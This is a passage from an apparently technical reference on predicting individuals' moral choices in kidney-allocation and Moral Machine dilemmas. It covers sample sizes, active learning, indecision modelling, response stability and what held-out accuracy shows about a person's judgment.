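The summary model's winner and the winner of the vote both come from the same fitted weights, so their agreement isn't evidence that the weights are right. If the sign of every weight in every voter's model were reversed, a model that favoured saving children would favour sacrificing them. Both winners would flip in every two-option dilemma, so they would still agree 98.2% of the time, but the accuracy of a model that had predicted 80% of its voter's choices would fall to 20%.

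Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning step only on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. They explain that they couldn't repeat the test on the Moral Machine data because nobody knows which option the 1.3 million voters would have chosen collectively. But they could have held back a few of each voter's answers and tried to predict them, as Kim and colleagues did with data from the same website.

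## How many comparisons must one person answer?

The kidney models reached about 90% accuracy after training on roughly 230 to 270 answers per person. Few people will judge that many dilemmas. Boerstler and colleagues excluded more than a third of their recruits for giving fewer than 300 answers. The minimum number of answers needed depends on how many parameters the model has, how consistently the person answers, and which pairs the researcher asks about.

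### The standard error of a weight

The answers determine a weight well if the log-likelihood falls steeply on either side of the fitted value, because other values would then make those answers much less probable. Fisher information measures this steepness. For the logistic model it is a matrix,

$$I(w) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j(1-p_j)\, d_j d_j^{\top},$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the person chooses A in comparison $j$, and $d_j$ is the difference row. The standard error of weight $k$ is the square root of the $k$-th diagonal entry of the inverse matrix. When the features vary independently of one another, as in the random kidney comparisons, it is roughly

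$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat{w}_k) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\,n \cdot \overline{p(1-p)} \cdot \overline{d_k^2}\,}} ,$$

where the bars denote averages over the comparisons.

In Study One a patient has zero, one or two dependents, so the squared difference between two random patients averages 4/3. If we assume that $p(1-p)$ averages 0.1, the standard error is 0.35 after one session of 60 answers and 0.16 after five sessions, or 300 answers. A fitted weight of 1.5 per dependent would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 2.2 after one session and 1.2 to 1.8 after five. The assumption of 0.1 is slightly generous for the people in that study, because the true average could not exceed 0.09 if the best possible model of a person were right 90% of the time.

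Even these figures are optimistic. Most of the information comes from close calls, in which one patient's advantages offset the other's, so the features are no longer independent in those comparisons. For a person who weighs all four features about equally, the full matrix gives standard errors of about 0.5 and 0.23. The extra uncertainty is in the overall size of the weights, which reflects the person's consistency, and doesn't affect the exchange rates between features.

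Consistent people need to answer fewer questions. The two people in the earlier example had identical exchange rates, but the more consistent one had weights three times as large. That person's answers are more predictable, so $p(1-p)$ averages about 0.07 instead of 0.16 and each answer carries less information, but the weights are also much larger compared with their errors. After 60 answers, the exchange rate between dependents and decades of life has a standard error of roughly 23% of its value for the more consistent person and 45% for the other.

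The choice of pairs can matter more than either of these. One answer adds $p(1-p)d^2$ to the information about the weight on dependents, or 0.13 for an average random pair. If one patient has two more dependents and the other features exactly cancel this, the answer adds 0.25 × 4 = 1.0, more than seven times as much. The obvious pair on which 99.5% of answers agreed adds 0.02. Random sampling produces many obvious pairs, but a researcher must already know roughly what the weights are to construct a balanced one.

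### Predicting choices takes fewer answers

A model can predict well even if its weights are quite inaccurate. A small error in the weights changes the predicted choice only when the two options' scores are nearly equal, and in those cases even the correct weights would predict little better than chance.

The table shows the size of this effect for a person with four equally important features and an average $p(1-p)$ of 0.1. The calculation treats score differences as normally distributed, which puts the best possible accuracy for this person at 86%.

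| Answers | Standard error of a weight (simple formula) | Accuracy lost through errors in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.50 | 2.3 points |
| 60 | 0.35 | 1.2 points |
| 300 | 0.16 | 0.3 points |

Increasing the number of answers from 60 to 300 more than halves the standard error but adds only about one percentage point of accuracy. A researcher who only wants to predict this person's choices could therefore reasonably stop after one session, but would need more answers to report how many years of life the person would trade for a dependent.

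If the model class is right and the sample is fairly large, fitting $k$ parameters to $n$ answers by maximum likelihood gives an expected held-out log loss about $k/(2n)$ above the best possible. With four weights and 60 answers, the excess is 0.033. The two-stage model with a context feature has 20 scores in Study One, so it would need 300 answers for the same excess. This suggests a rule of thumb of 15 answers per parameter, although constraints and regularisation can reduce the number considerably.

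### Learning curves from 10 to 100 comparisons

Cousins and colleagues also trained their models on smaller sets, from 10 to 100 comparisons per person. They report that the two-stage model needed fewer comparisons than the other methods to reach high accuracy, and that its advantage was clear for the simulated decision-makers. They plot the accuracy curves but don't give the accuracies in the text or say where each curve flattens. Their results therefore support a ranking of the methods but don't establish the minimum number of answers a person must give.

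The ranking is surprising because the two-stage model has more to estimate than logistic regression does. The most likely explanation is that requiring each feature's score to move in only one direction helps even more in small samples. The two-stage model should beat logistic regression on the simulated decision-makers anyway, because their thresholds suit it. The evidence for real participants is weaker. If the researchers used the same procedure at every sample size, then with 10 training answers they chose among four candidate context features using two held-out answers, which are hardly enough to tell the candidates apart.

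We have to infer where the curves flatten. Under the assumptions of the table above, a four-weight linear model is within a percentage point of its best accuracy by 100 answers, and the further 168 or so in the full training sets add only about half a point. Decision trees should level off later, because each leaf relies on a small share of the answers. Suppose a leaf covers comparisons in which the person chooses A 70% of the time. If five training answers reach that leaf, there is a 16% chance that most of them are B, in which case the tree will predict the wrong option there. With 12 answers the risk falls to 8%, but a tree with 32 leaves needs almost 400 answers to put 12 in each.

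### Fourteen answers and 23 weights

Study One provided about 67 training answers for each weight in the linear model. Noothigattu and colleagues' Moral Machine data provided about 0.6 per weight, so at least nine independent combinations of the 23 weights have infinite standard errors.

The rule of thumb would require 345 answers, or about 27 Moral Machine sessions. With 14 answers, the formula for excess log loss gives 0.82, more than the 0.69 a model would get by giving every option 50%. The approximation no longer holds with so few answers, but it shows how far the data fall short. The missing information has to come from other people's answers (through shrinkage) or from better questions.

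### Choosing the next question

Active learning uses the answers so far to choose the next pair. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested it with this procedure:

1. Ask the person about a pair and record the choice.
2. Fit a model to all the answers collected so far.
3. Generate 1,000 random candidate pairs.
4. Score each candidate by how much its answer should reveal.
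5. Ask about the candidate with the highest score, and repeat until the questions run out.

They compared two ways of scoring the candidates. The simpler one picks the pair with the smallest score difference under the current model, because a question near the current boundary between A and B should rule out about half of the version space, the range of weights compatible with the answers so far.

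The other is Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. It keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights and looks for a pair on which plausible weights make confident but conflicting predictions. Formally, it maximises

$$H(y \mid \text{pair}, S) - \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[H(y \mid \text{pair}, f)\big],$$

where $S$ is the set of answers so far, $f$ is one plausible model, $y$ is the answer, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a choice with probability $p$, entropy is $-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$.

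Suppose the average prediction is 50% for each of two pairs, so the first term is 0.69 for both. For the first pair, every plausible set of weights gives A a probability of 50%. The second term is then also 0.69, and the expected gain is zero because the answer can't help distinguish between the sets of weights. For the second pair, half of the plausible sets of weights give A a probability of 90% and the other half give it 10%. The second term is 0.33 and the expected gain is 0.37, because either answer would be strong evidence against one half. The version-space method could choose either pair.

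### When active learning stops helping

Keswani and colleagues simulated 50 people in each condition, mostly with random linear weights on 3 to 15 features. Each simulated person answered between 5 and 50 questions. They then fitted a linear model and measured its accuracy on 1,000 other comparisons. Both active methods of choosing questions beat random selection in every case where the simulated people had fixed linear weights and answered without noise.

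The effect of noise depended on its source. In one version, the simulated person computed the score difference correctly and then added random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. BALD still beat random questions at high noise levels, and at $\sigma = 2$ it was ahead after as few as 20 comparisons. With five features, that much noise would make a simulated person go against their own weights in roughly 12% of random comparisons. The version-space method lost its advantage as the noise increased, probably because it keeps choosing pairs on which a noisy person's answer is nearly random.

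In the other version, the person's weights varied from one question to the next. Both active methods then did about as well as random questions at almost every noise level. This may be because active learning favours pairs of patients with large, offsetting differences on several features, and varying weights have the largest effect on those pairs.

Active question selection also lost most of its benefit when the model class was wrong. When the simulated people followed shallow decision trees but the researchers fitted linear weights, BALD was marginally better than random questions after 30 comparisons with many features. With few features, both active methods were about as good as random questions or worse. The active methods still helped when people used a few interactions between features, but their advantage shrank as people relied more on features missing from the model. The algorithm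 chooses questions that distinguish between sets of linear weights, and those questions may not reveal that the person isn't using linear weights.

Active learning did worst when simulated people changed their minds, meaning that their weights changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. With five features, BALD overtook random questions within about 20 comparisons of the change, even when the change was complete. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the test, and sometimes did worse, because they kept choosing questions based on outdated answers. Such changes are a realistic worry, since many of Boerstler and colleagues' participants had noticeably different fitted weights in different sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving recent ones more weight.

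No real person answered these questions, so the results show when active learning is risky but not how common those conditions are. Linear models predict the kidney choices well, which suggests that a wrong model class may be a smaller problem there than in the tree simulations. But researchers comparing model classes should be careful, because questions chosen to suit a linear model may be poor training data for a tree. The test set should consist of separately drawn random pairs, because pairs chosen for being hard to predict would make the model look less accurate than it is on ordinary comparisons.

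A less risky option is to ask each new person a fixed set of questions that proved informative about earlier participants. Such a set would avoid many of the obvious pairs without depending on the new person's first answers, and Keswani and colleagues propose it as a benchmark for future tests.

### Letting people report indecision

If people could report being undecided instead of having to choose, that answer would show that the two options' scores are close. Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate how many fewer questions people could answer if the model had this extra information.

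Their simulated people add up the evidence for each option separately. Every feature that favours A contributes its weight times the size of the gap to A's total, and the features that favour B do the same for B. If the two totals together fall below one threshold, the person is indifferent. If the evidence is strong enough but one side's lead is too small a share of it, the person is conflicted. Here is how this works when both thresholds are 0.4, leaving out noise:

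| Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Sum | A's lead as a share of the sum | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 64% | A |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 9% | Conflicted |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 60% | Indifferent |

The simulation used five features and 40 randomly drawn sets of weights. For each set, BALD chose 100 questions, each from 50 random candidates. Flanigan and Si measured the total absolute error in the weights, which is at most 2 because each set adds up to 1. They also measured average regret, which is how much a decision-maker would lose by following the learned weights, as a share of the gap between the best and worst available options. The results below are for thresholds of 0.4.

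| Treatment of indecision | Weight error after 100 questions | Average regret after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person reports conflict or indifference, and the model uses both | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Person always makes a choice, with exactly the noise the model assumes | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Person reports indecision, and the model discards those answers | 0.34 | 1.8% |

With indecision reports, the weight error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. The forced-choice model still had three times that error after 100, so it needs at least four times as many questions to learn accurate weights. A single "undecided" button worked almost as well as separate buttons for conflict and indifference, and learning the thresholds along with the weights barely slowed the model down. Discarding undecided answers was worse than forcing a choice because it selectively removed close comparisons.

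The savings matter less for predicting choices, because after 25 forced choices the model's decisions already lost only 1.2% of the available range. In a separate simulation, Flanigan and Si made undecided people choose by tossing a coin, by following their most important decisive feature, or by favouring the candidate most like themselves. The learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error, but average regret was only 0.5% to 2.6%. The questions had continued until the model's estimates settled, so more of the same questions would probably not have corrected the weights.

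The simulated people's consistency probably explains part of the reduction in comparisons. Their choices and reports of conflict include noise, but they always report indifference when the evidence falls below the threshold. Each report of indifference therefore puts an exact limit on the possible weights, which a real person's report could not do. Flanigan and Si also warn that people might press "undecided" to avoid the effort of deciding, and that the benefit could be smaller with randomly chosen questions.

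People do seem to feel indecision that they could report. Flanigan and Si found signs of it, such as going back and forth or calling the choice difficult, in the transcripts of 18 of the 20 kidney interviews. Eight participants showed such signs in at least two of their three comparisons. In kidney experiments by McElfresh and colleagues, participants often chose "undecided" when they had that option. No one has yet tested whether real reports of indecision would reduce the number of questions a person must answer.

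### Rough requirements by model class

The inferred requirements below mostly follow the rule of 15 answers per parameter and assume random questions, forced choices and a person of typical consistency. These are the numbers of answers needed to predict choices; estimating the weights accurately would take several times as many. Unless the table says otherwise, the measured accuracies are those Cousins and colleagues reported for Study One, with about 268 training answers per person. Fewer answers might have been enough for the same accuracy. The neural network did well with far fewer answers than the rule would require, so the rule is a poor guide for neural networks.

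| Model class | Parameters | Answers needed per person (inferred) | Accuracy (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 4 features | 4 | About 60 | 90% |
| Two-stage, no context feature | 8 | About 120 | 89% for simulated people, with 700 answers each |
| Two-stage, one context feature | 20 | About 300, probably fewer because of its constraints | 90% |
| Decision tree | Depends on its size | Several hundred | 83% |
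| Random forest | Depends on its size | Probably fewer than a single tree | 86% |
| Neural network | 211 | Over 3,000 by the rule, clearly too many | 89% |
| Linear, 23 Moral Machine features | 23 | About 345 | Not measured for individuals |
| Hierarchical linear, 18 Moral Machine features | 18, plus the group's | About 8, if many other people's answers are available | No figure stated, but better than separate fits to the same 8 answers in Kim and colleagues' test |

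## How much worse are predictions on close calls, and how much of the error is the person's own inconsistency?

A model that correctly predicts 90% of a person's answers makes most of its mistakes on close calls, where the two patients' scores are nearly equal. People also contradict themselves most often on those pairs, so even the best possible model would get some of them wrong.

### Accuracy at each score difference

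Suppose a linear utility model has exactly the right weights for someone, and that person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry rule. The best prediction is then always the higher-scoring patient, whom the person chooses with probability $\sigma(|m|)$, where $m$ is the difference between the two patients' scores.

| Score difference | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 52% | 62% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 99% |

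At a difference of 0.1, even a model with the person's exact weights predicts barely better than a coin toss. Overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on which pairs the survey contains. The table below compares how the same perfect model of one person does on two invented surveys.

| | Pairs at 0.5 | Pairs at 2 | Pairs at 5 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier survey | 20% | 30% | 50% | 89% |
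| Harder survey | 50% | 30% | 20% | 77% |

The person and the model are the same in both surveys, but accuracy differs by 11 percentage points before rounding. Even in the easier survey, the closest fifth of the pairs accounts for two thirds of the mistakes. A fitted model would be slightly less accurate than this one, mostly on close pairs.

### What 90% means without the easy pairs

About 37% of random comparisons in Study One are dominance pairs, which involve no trade-off. Suppose a model predicts 99% of those correctly and 90% of all pairs. Its accuracy $x$ on the remaining pairs then follows from

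$$0.37 \times 0.99 + 0.63\,x = 0.90, \qquad x \approx 0.85 .$$

About 96% of the mistakes would fall on these remaining pairs, nearly all of which require a trade-off.

This calculation is only illustrative. It assumes that everybody agrees which direction is better on each feature. It also takes the 99% from pairs with large, obvious differences, but some dominance pairs differ only by two drinks a day, which a person might ignore. If the model were right on only 95% of dominance pairs, its accuracy on the rest would be 87%.

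By the same arithmetic, the gaps between models are wider on the remaining pairs. A decision tree with 83% accuracy overall would score 74% on them, so its deficit of 7 points would become 11. Study Two has five features with more values each, and only about 16% of its random pairs are dominance pairs, assuming that everyone prefers lower obesity. An overall accuracy of 90% there implies about 88% on the rest, so it is slightly more impressive than 90% in Study One.

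### Asking the same question again

A wrong prediction on a close call could come from an error in the model or from the person's own inconsistency. Boerstler and colleagues could partly separate the two because they repeated six comparisons in each study, once per session in Study One and twice per session in Study Two. They switched the patients between left and right and shuffled the features to make the repeats less noticeable. For each person and repeated comparison, they calculated response stability, the share of times the person gave their more frequent answer.

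Average stability was at least 99% on Study Two's three uncontroversial pairs and 86% to 88% on the three controversial ones. One controversial pair offered a choice between an underweight patient with one elderly dependent and ten years to gain, and an obese patient with no dependents and twenty years to gain. The underweight patient had waited longer, but the obese patient would be able to work more hours. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

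The closeness of the two scores seems to explain this better than the number of differing features does. Across the controversial pairs, stability correlated at 0.43 with the score difference under the person's own fitted weights. One uncontroversial pair differed on all five features, as the controversial ones did, but its stability was 99%.

That correlation may be slightly inflated. Boerstler and colleagues fitted the weights to all of a person's answers, including those to repeated pairs, and when someone keeps switching between two patients, the fitting brings those patients' scores closer together. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided this problem in a larger study by fitting the weights only to pairs that were not repeated. They also found that stability fell as the scores got closer.

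A pair of patients can divide a group and still be an easy choice for most people in it. The two patients at the start of this reference, one a drinker and the other with a child and two serious crimes, split the answers 41% to 59%. But 12 of the 19 participants in Study One made the same choice every time they saw that pair. The other seven had an average stability of about 72%, and four of them were between 60% and 70%, roughly what they would get by tossing a coin. Few participants were close to the study's average stability of 90%. A model fitted to each person could predict choices on this pair very well for the 12 consistent people and not much better than chance for those four, but its accuracy figure would combine their results.

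### Slower answers

In Study Two, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. This is evidence against carelessness as the cause of their inconsistency, since careless answers should be quick.

| Controversial pair | Share choosing the more popular patient | Response stability | Mean time for usual answers | Mean time for unusual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63% | 86% | 10.0 s | 11.4 s |
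| Second | 53% | 86% | 9.1 s | 13.7 s |
| Third | 72% | 88% | 9.1 s | 12.4 s |

After each choice, a window asked participants to confirm it or go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of trials for each repeated pair, so most reversals were probably not slips they noticed immediately. Comparisons between participants give weaker evidence, since those who took longer on a controversial pair were only slightly less consistent in their choices on it (correlation −0.16).

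Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Moral Machine, where people answered faster when their model was more certain. They fitted the hierarchical model to 22,451 judgments by 1,727 US respondents and measured its certainty as the distance between its predicted probability of swerving and 50%. They excluded responses that took more than two minutes from the response-time comparison. The model had no access to response times, so this is some evidence that its close calls are also close calls for people. But scenes with many different characters also take longer to read, and Kim and colleagues don't separate reading time from deciding time.

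### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose a person gives their usual answer to a pair of patients with probability $p$, independently each time. A model given only this pair can't be right more than a fraction $p$ of the time, and it reaches $p$ by always predicting the usual answer. The accuracy ceiling for a test is the average of $p$ over all its pairs.

When the person answers the same pair at two sittings, the answers match if both are the usual one or both are the unusual one, so

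$$P(\text{match}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2 .$$

Solving this for $p$ gives the ceiling implied by a given rate of agreement.

| Agreement between two sittings | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy ceiling for that pair | 72% | 82% | 89% | 95% |

A person who gives the same answer twice 80% of the time can therefore be predicted 89% of the time. A model can predict the person's answer better than their own earlier answer does, because the earlier answer is sometimes the unusual one.

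The conversion is exact only for a single pair, or for pairs with the same $p$. Suppose someone is certain about 60% of the pairs and tosses a coin on the other 40%. Their two sittings agree on 80% of the answers, as before, but the ceiling is now 80%. When average agreement is 80%, the ceiling can be anywhere from 80% to 89%, depending on how unevenly the person's uncertainty is spread across the pairs.

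Response stability estimates $p$ directly, but it is biased upward because the researcher picks the "usual" answer after seeing the results. In ten tosses of a fair coin, for example, the more frequent side comes up 62% of the time on average. The figure is 66% for six tosses and 59% for 20. The bias is small for people who strongly prefer one patient. Counting matches between pairs of answers is less biased. If someone chooses the same patient in 8 out of 10 presentations, 29 of the 45 possible pairs match, or 64%, which implies a $p$ of about 77% instead of 80%.

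The person's own inconsistency may account for about half of the models' 10% error. This estimate is rough because Boerstler and colleagues chose the repeated pairs to be either very easy or very controversial. In Study One, the three harder pairs had an average stability of 93%. If all non-dominance pairs were about that stable, and dominance pairs were 99% stable, the ceiling would be about 95%. A model with 90% accuracy would then be 5 points below the ceiling, and the person's inconsistency would account for the other 5 points of error.

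The same calculation for Study Two gives a ceiling of 89%, slightly below the 90% that the best model achieved. Sampling error could explain some of this gap, but the more likely explanation is that ordinary trade-offs are easier than pairs chosen to divide people. If people answered random pairs as consistently as they answered the six repeated pairs on average, the ceiling would be 93%, and inconsistency would account for 7 of the model's 10 percentage points of error. It therefore seems plausible that inconsistency accounts for around half of the error, or somewhat more, in both studies. Measuring the share properly would require repeating a random sample of pairs, which neither study did.

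### Noise or a change of mind?

The ceiling assumes that $p$ stays constant, so low stability doesn't prove that someone is unpredictable. Someone who picks Patient A in the first five sessions and Patient B in the last five has a stability of 50%, the same as someone who decides by coin toss and happens to split evenly. But a model given the time of the change could predict every one of the first person's answers.

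Boerstler and colleagues looked for such changes by fitting a separate model to each session's answers. They used each model to predict the choice in every possible comparison, then counted how often two models agreed. They did the same for their simulated respondents, who always follow a strict order of priorities. To compare people with each other, they used models fitted to all of each person's sessions.

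| Average agreement | Study One, random forest | Study One, logistic regression | Study Two, random forest | Study Two, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of one person | 81% | 85% | 80% | 83% |
| Two sessions of a respondent who never varies | 88% | 90% | 89% | 89% |
| Two different people | 75% | 80% | 73% | 78% |

Even for the respondent who never varies, the session models disagree on 10% to 12% of pairs. That disagreement comes entirely from fitting each model to about 60 answers, since a different set of pairs gives a slightly different fit. Treating the raw 81% to 85% as a measure of how much people change their moral views would therefore greatly exaggerate the change.

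Boerstler and colleagues treat the remaining gap of roughly 6 to 9 points as evidence that participants changed how they decided. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the simulated respondents answered without noise. Noisy answers would also make a person's models less similar from one session to the next, even if the person's weights stayed constant.

A rough calculation suggests how much two models of the same person could differ through noise alone. It assumes a person with constant weights, four equally important features and an accuracy ceiling between 86% and 90%. Like Boerstler and colleagues, it fits each logistic regression to 60 answers, with both patients' features as inputs. Two such models would agree on about 86% to 89% of all pairs, compared with an average of 85% for the real participants in Study One. The calculation uses a large-sample approximation, which probably overstates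 agreement for so few answers. Most of the disagreement between the participants' models, and perhaps all of it, could therefore be ordinary noise. A fairer comparison would simulate respondents with each participant's fitted weights and level of noise.

The low agreement also makes the figures for different people look less surprising. The models behind those figures used up to ten times as many answers, so they contain much less sampling error. The small gap between "one person" and "two people" in the table therefore doesn't show that people agree with themselves only slightly more than with others.

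### Does agreement fall with time?

Comparing sessions at different intervals is a better test of whether people's priorities drift. If they do, agreement should fall as the interval grows. Sampling error and momentary noise should reduce agreement equally whether two sessions are two days or eight days apart.

Keswani and colleagues had 404 people each complete three to five sessions of 60 comparisons between kidney patients, with consecutive sessions about 45 hours apart on average. Each patient was described by eight features, including the chance that the body would reject the kidney. The researchers repeated six pairs twice in every session. People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

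The researchers fitted a logistic model to each session and measured agreement between sessions, corrected for chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12. This decline is better evidence of real change than the session models in the earlier study, because constant noise can't produce it. The weak correlation suggests that the change over a week is small for most people. It may also partly reflect practice, since the sessions furthest apart include the earliest ones, when people were still getting used to the task.

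Keswani and colleagues then divided participants at the median of response stability and again at the median of agreement between session models.

| | Similar session models | Dissimilar session models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unstable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

People with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on and gave more weight to the one that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired or working out what they thought, and their choices don't show which. The 55 people whose answers were unstable but whose models were similar from session to session used many features throughout and changed little, as you would expect if they had steady priorities but faced frequent close calls.

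The largest group, with unstable answers and dissimilar models, appeared to change the importance of features the most. But this is weak evidence that their values changed, because the researchers measured change by adding up the squared differences from one session to the next. Sampling error in the session models inflates this total, so people with more of it seem to change more even if their priorities stay the same. This group also answered faster than the 55 people with similar models, which may mean that some of them were paying less attention. The earlier study found that people's unusual answers were slower than their usual ones, but this is compatible because it compared answers rather than people.

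### How instability affects prediction

For the 153 people with unstable answers and dissimilar models, a neural scoring model fitted to each individual had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for the 147 people who were stable on both measures. This gap is partly true by definition, because noisy answers both reduce stability and limit how accurate any model can be. GPT-2, a small language model, had a gap of only 5 points when fine-tuned on everyone's answers together, but its error rate was higher in every group than that of the individually fitted models. Fitting to individuals seems to have improved predictions most for the stable people.

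Keswani and colleagues also trained a model on a single session and tracked its errors over later sessions. For the 153 least stable people, errors increased significantly with the number of questions since training in three of four cases. Their regression for models trained on the first session can be used to estimate the size of this increase, assuming it uses natural logarithms.

| Group | Error 10 questions after training | Error 240 questions after training |
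|---|---|---|
| Stable on both measures | 15% | 17% |
| Unstable on both measures | 27% | 31% |

Prediction errors for the unstable group were already 12 points higher ten questions after training, and the gap widened by only about 2 points over the following sessions. Retraining the model regularly could remove some of the increase over time, but the initial gap probably comes from noisy answers and the difficulty of fitting a neural network to 60 answers.

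These error rates are higher than in the earlier kidney surveys, but the difference doesn't show that the new participants were less consistent. With eight features varying independently, only a few percent of random pairs are dominance pairs, so the test contains far fewer easy questions. Each model also had much less training data.

### Modelling indecision

All these results come from surveys that forced people to choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh and colleagues tested what happens when people can flip a coin instead. In their first experiment, 60 people had to choose a patient in each of 15 comparisons, while another 62 could choose a patient or flip a coin. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents.

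| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 83% | 17% | – |
| Coin allowed | 62% | 8% | 30% |

If the coin-flippers had no preference, their answers should have split evenly when they were forced to choose, and the more popular patient would have received about 77% of the choices. That patient actually received 83%. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the answers that would have been coin flips went to the more popular patient when people had to choose.

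In one comparison, 35 of the 62 people who could flip a coin did so, yet 54 of the 60 who had to choose picked the same patient. The researchers describe a typical case in which two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Most people would rather toss a coin, but nearly all favour the lighter drinker if forced to choose. The Bradley-Terry rule treats such a pair as a close call and predicts inconsistent answers, but the forced answers may be highly predictable because the patients differ in only one way. A small score difference is therefore a better sign of unpredictability when large advantages on each side cancel out than when the patients are almost the same.

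A second experiment compared several models of indecision. Two groups of 132 people each judged 40 random pairs, and only one group could flip a coin. The researchers dropped 26 people from that group because they never used the coin, then fitted each model to 20 of a person's answers and tested it on the other 20.

Every model assigns scores to the available responses, adds random noise, and selects the response with the highest total. With the same Gumbel noise that produces the Bradley-Terry rule, the probability of response $r$ is

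$$P(r) = \frac{e^{S_r}}{e^{S_A} + e^{S_B} + e^{S_{\text{coin}}}} .$$

The simplest explanation is that people flip a coin when the patients' values are close. A model of this sets $S_A = u(A) - u(B)$, $S_B = u(B) - u(A)$ and $S_{\text{coin}} = \lambda$, where $u$ is a patient's value and $\lambda$ is a threshold fitted to the person. With a threshold of 1 and a value difference of 0.5 in favour of A, the model predicts that the person chooses A 33% of the time, B 12%, and the coin 55%. If the difference is 3, the person chooses the coin only 12% of the time.

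The other models change the scores to represent different reasons for indecision. The table gives each model's median log loss on the held-out answers.

| The person is undecided when | Score for A | Score for the coin | Log loss, coin allowed | Log loss, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patients' values are close | u(A) − u(B) | λ | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| The values are far apart | u(A) − u(B) | Twice the difference in value, minus λ | 0.90 | 0.47 |
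| Both patients have low values | u(A) | λ | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Both patients have high values | u(A) | Twice the lower value, minus λ | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Neither patient is better on every feature | A's smallest advantage on any feature | λ | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Standard logit model | – | – | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Neural network | – | – | 1.15 | 0.49 |
| Random guessing | – | – | 1.10 | 0.69 |

When people could flip a coin, the best indecision model modestly reduced log loss, from 0.90 to 0.83. The geometric mean probability given to the person's actual response rose from about 41% with the standard model to 44% with the best indecision model, compared with 33% for guessing among three responses. No single explanation fitted everyone, although with 20 test answers per person, chance probably determined which model came first for many of them.

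The improvement looks larger for forced choices, where log loss fell from 0.55 to 0.47. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that indecision models represent people's decisions better than the standard model even when people can't express indecision. But the theory that people are undecided when values are close did no better than the opposite theory, that they are undecided when values are far apart. If unexpressed indecision caused the improvement, at least one of the two should have done worse.

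A simpler explanation is the scale of the scores. In both of these models, A's score is $u(A)-u(B)$ and B's is the negative of that, so the two scores differ by twice the difference in value. In the standard logit model, they differ by only the difference itself. Normally this wouldn't matter, because fitting could double the standard model's weights. But the researchers searched only for weights between −1 and 1, which probably kept the standard model from making predictions as confident as these people's consistency justified. The models based on low or high values also lack the doubling, and their log losses are almost identical to the standard model's. Comparing the models without limits on the weights would show whether any advantage remains.

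Indecision is also hard to predict when the training data include it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* reused the second experiment's data, training shared models on everybody's first 30 answers and testing them on the last ten. A decision tree predicted 78% of responses when people had to choose a patient, but only 64% when they could also flip a coin. A neural network's accuracy fell from 77% to 67%. Some of that drop is unavoidable because the coin adds a third possible response. But language models fine-tuned on the same answers missed more than three quarters of the coin flips, and when they did predict a flip, the person had usually chosen a patient.

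## What does a high accuracy figure show about a person's moral judgment?

A held-out accuracy of 90% shows that a model reproduces about nine in ten of one person's answers to new pairs, provided that the new pairs come from the same source as those used to fit the model. That would be enough for some purposes, such as a tool that alerts a member of a transplant committee when their vote departs from their usual pattern. The tool only has to predict the usual vote, and a false alarm takes up a few seconds. Cousins and colleagues, who designed their two-stage model to imitate human reasoning, accept that predicting behaviour may be enough in applications such as online recommendations.

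High accuracy alone does not show that the person decides by the model's rule, that the model will also work on unfamiliar cases, or that its predictions reflect what the person believes is right.

### Equally accurate models can disagree

Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of the test pairs. When there are only two options, two models that are both wrong have made the same prediction, so they disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are their error rates, and $e_{12}$ is the share of pairs on which both are wrong, then

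$$\text{disagreement} = e_1 + e_2 - 2e_{12} .$$

Two models that are each wrong in 10% of cases can disagree in up to 20% of cases, if they never make the same mistake. A hospital that switched from one model to the other could then give one kidney in five to a different patient, and the accuracy figures would provide no reason to prefer either model.

The two models probably disagree less often than that, because some of their mistakes come from the person's inconsistency. When the person departs from a habit, every model that has learned the habit gets that answer wrong. If half of each model's mistakes were shared for this reason, the two models could disagree on at most 10% of pairs. But this limit applies only to pairs like those in the test, and the models could disagree every time on other kinds of cases.

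Three models fitted to the same person can support different descriptions of that person, as in the case of participant P4 in Study One. The table lists what Cousins and colleagues inferred about P4 from each model, with the model's accuracy on P4's held-out answers in brackets.

| Pattern in P4's choices | Two-stage model (78%) | Logistic regression (76%) | Decision tree (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
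| Dependents and drinking matter most | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Past crimes hardly matter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Life gained matters only if the patient has no dependents | Yes | No | Yes |
| The first dependent matters much more than the second | Yes | No | Yes |
| Life gained and drinking have thresholds that depend on the number of dependents | Yes | No | No |

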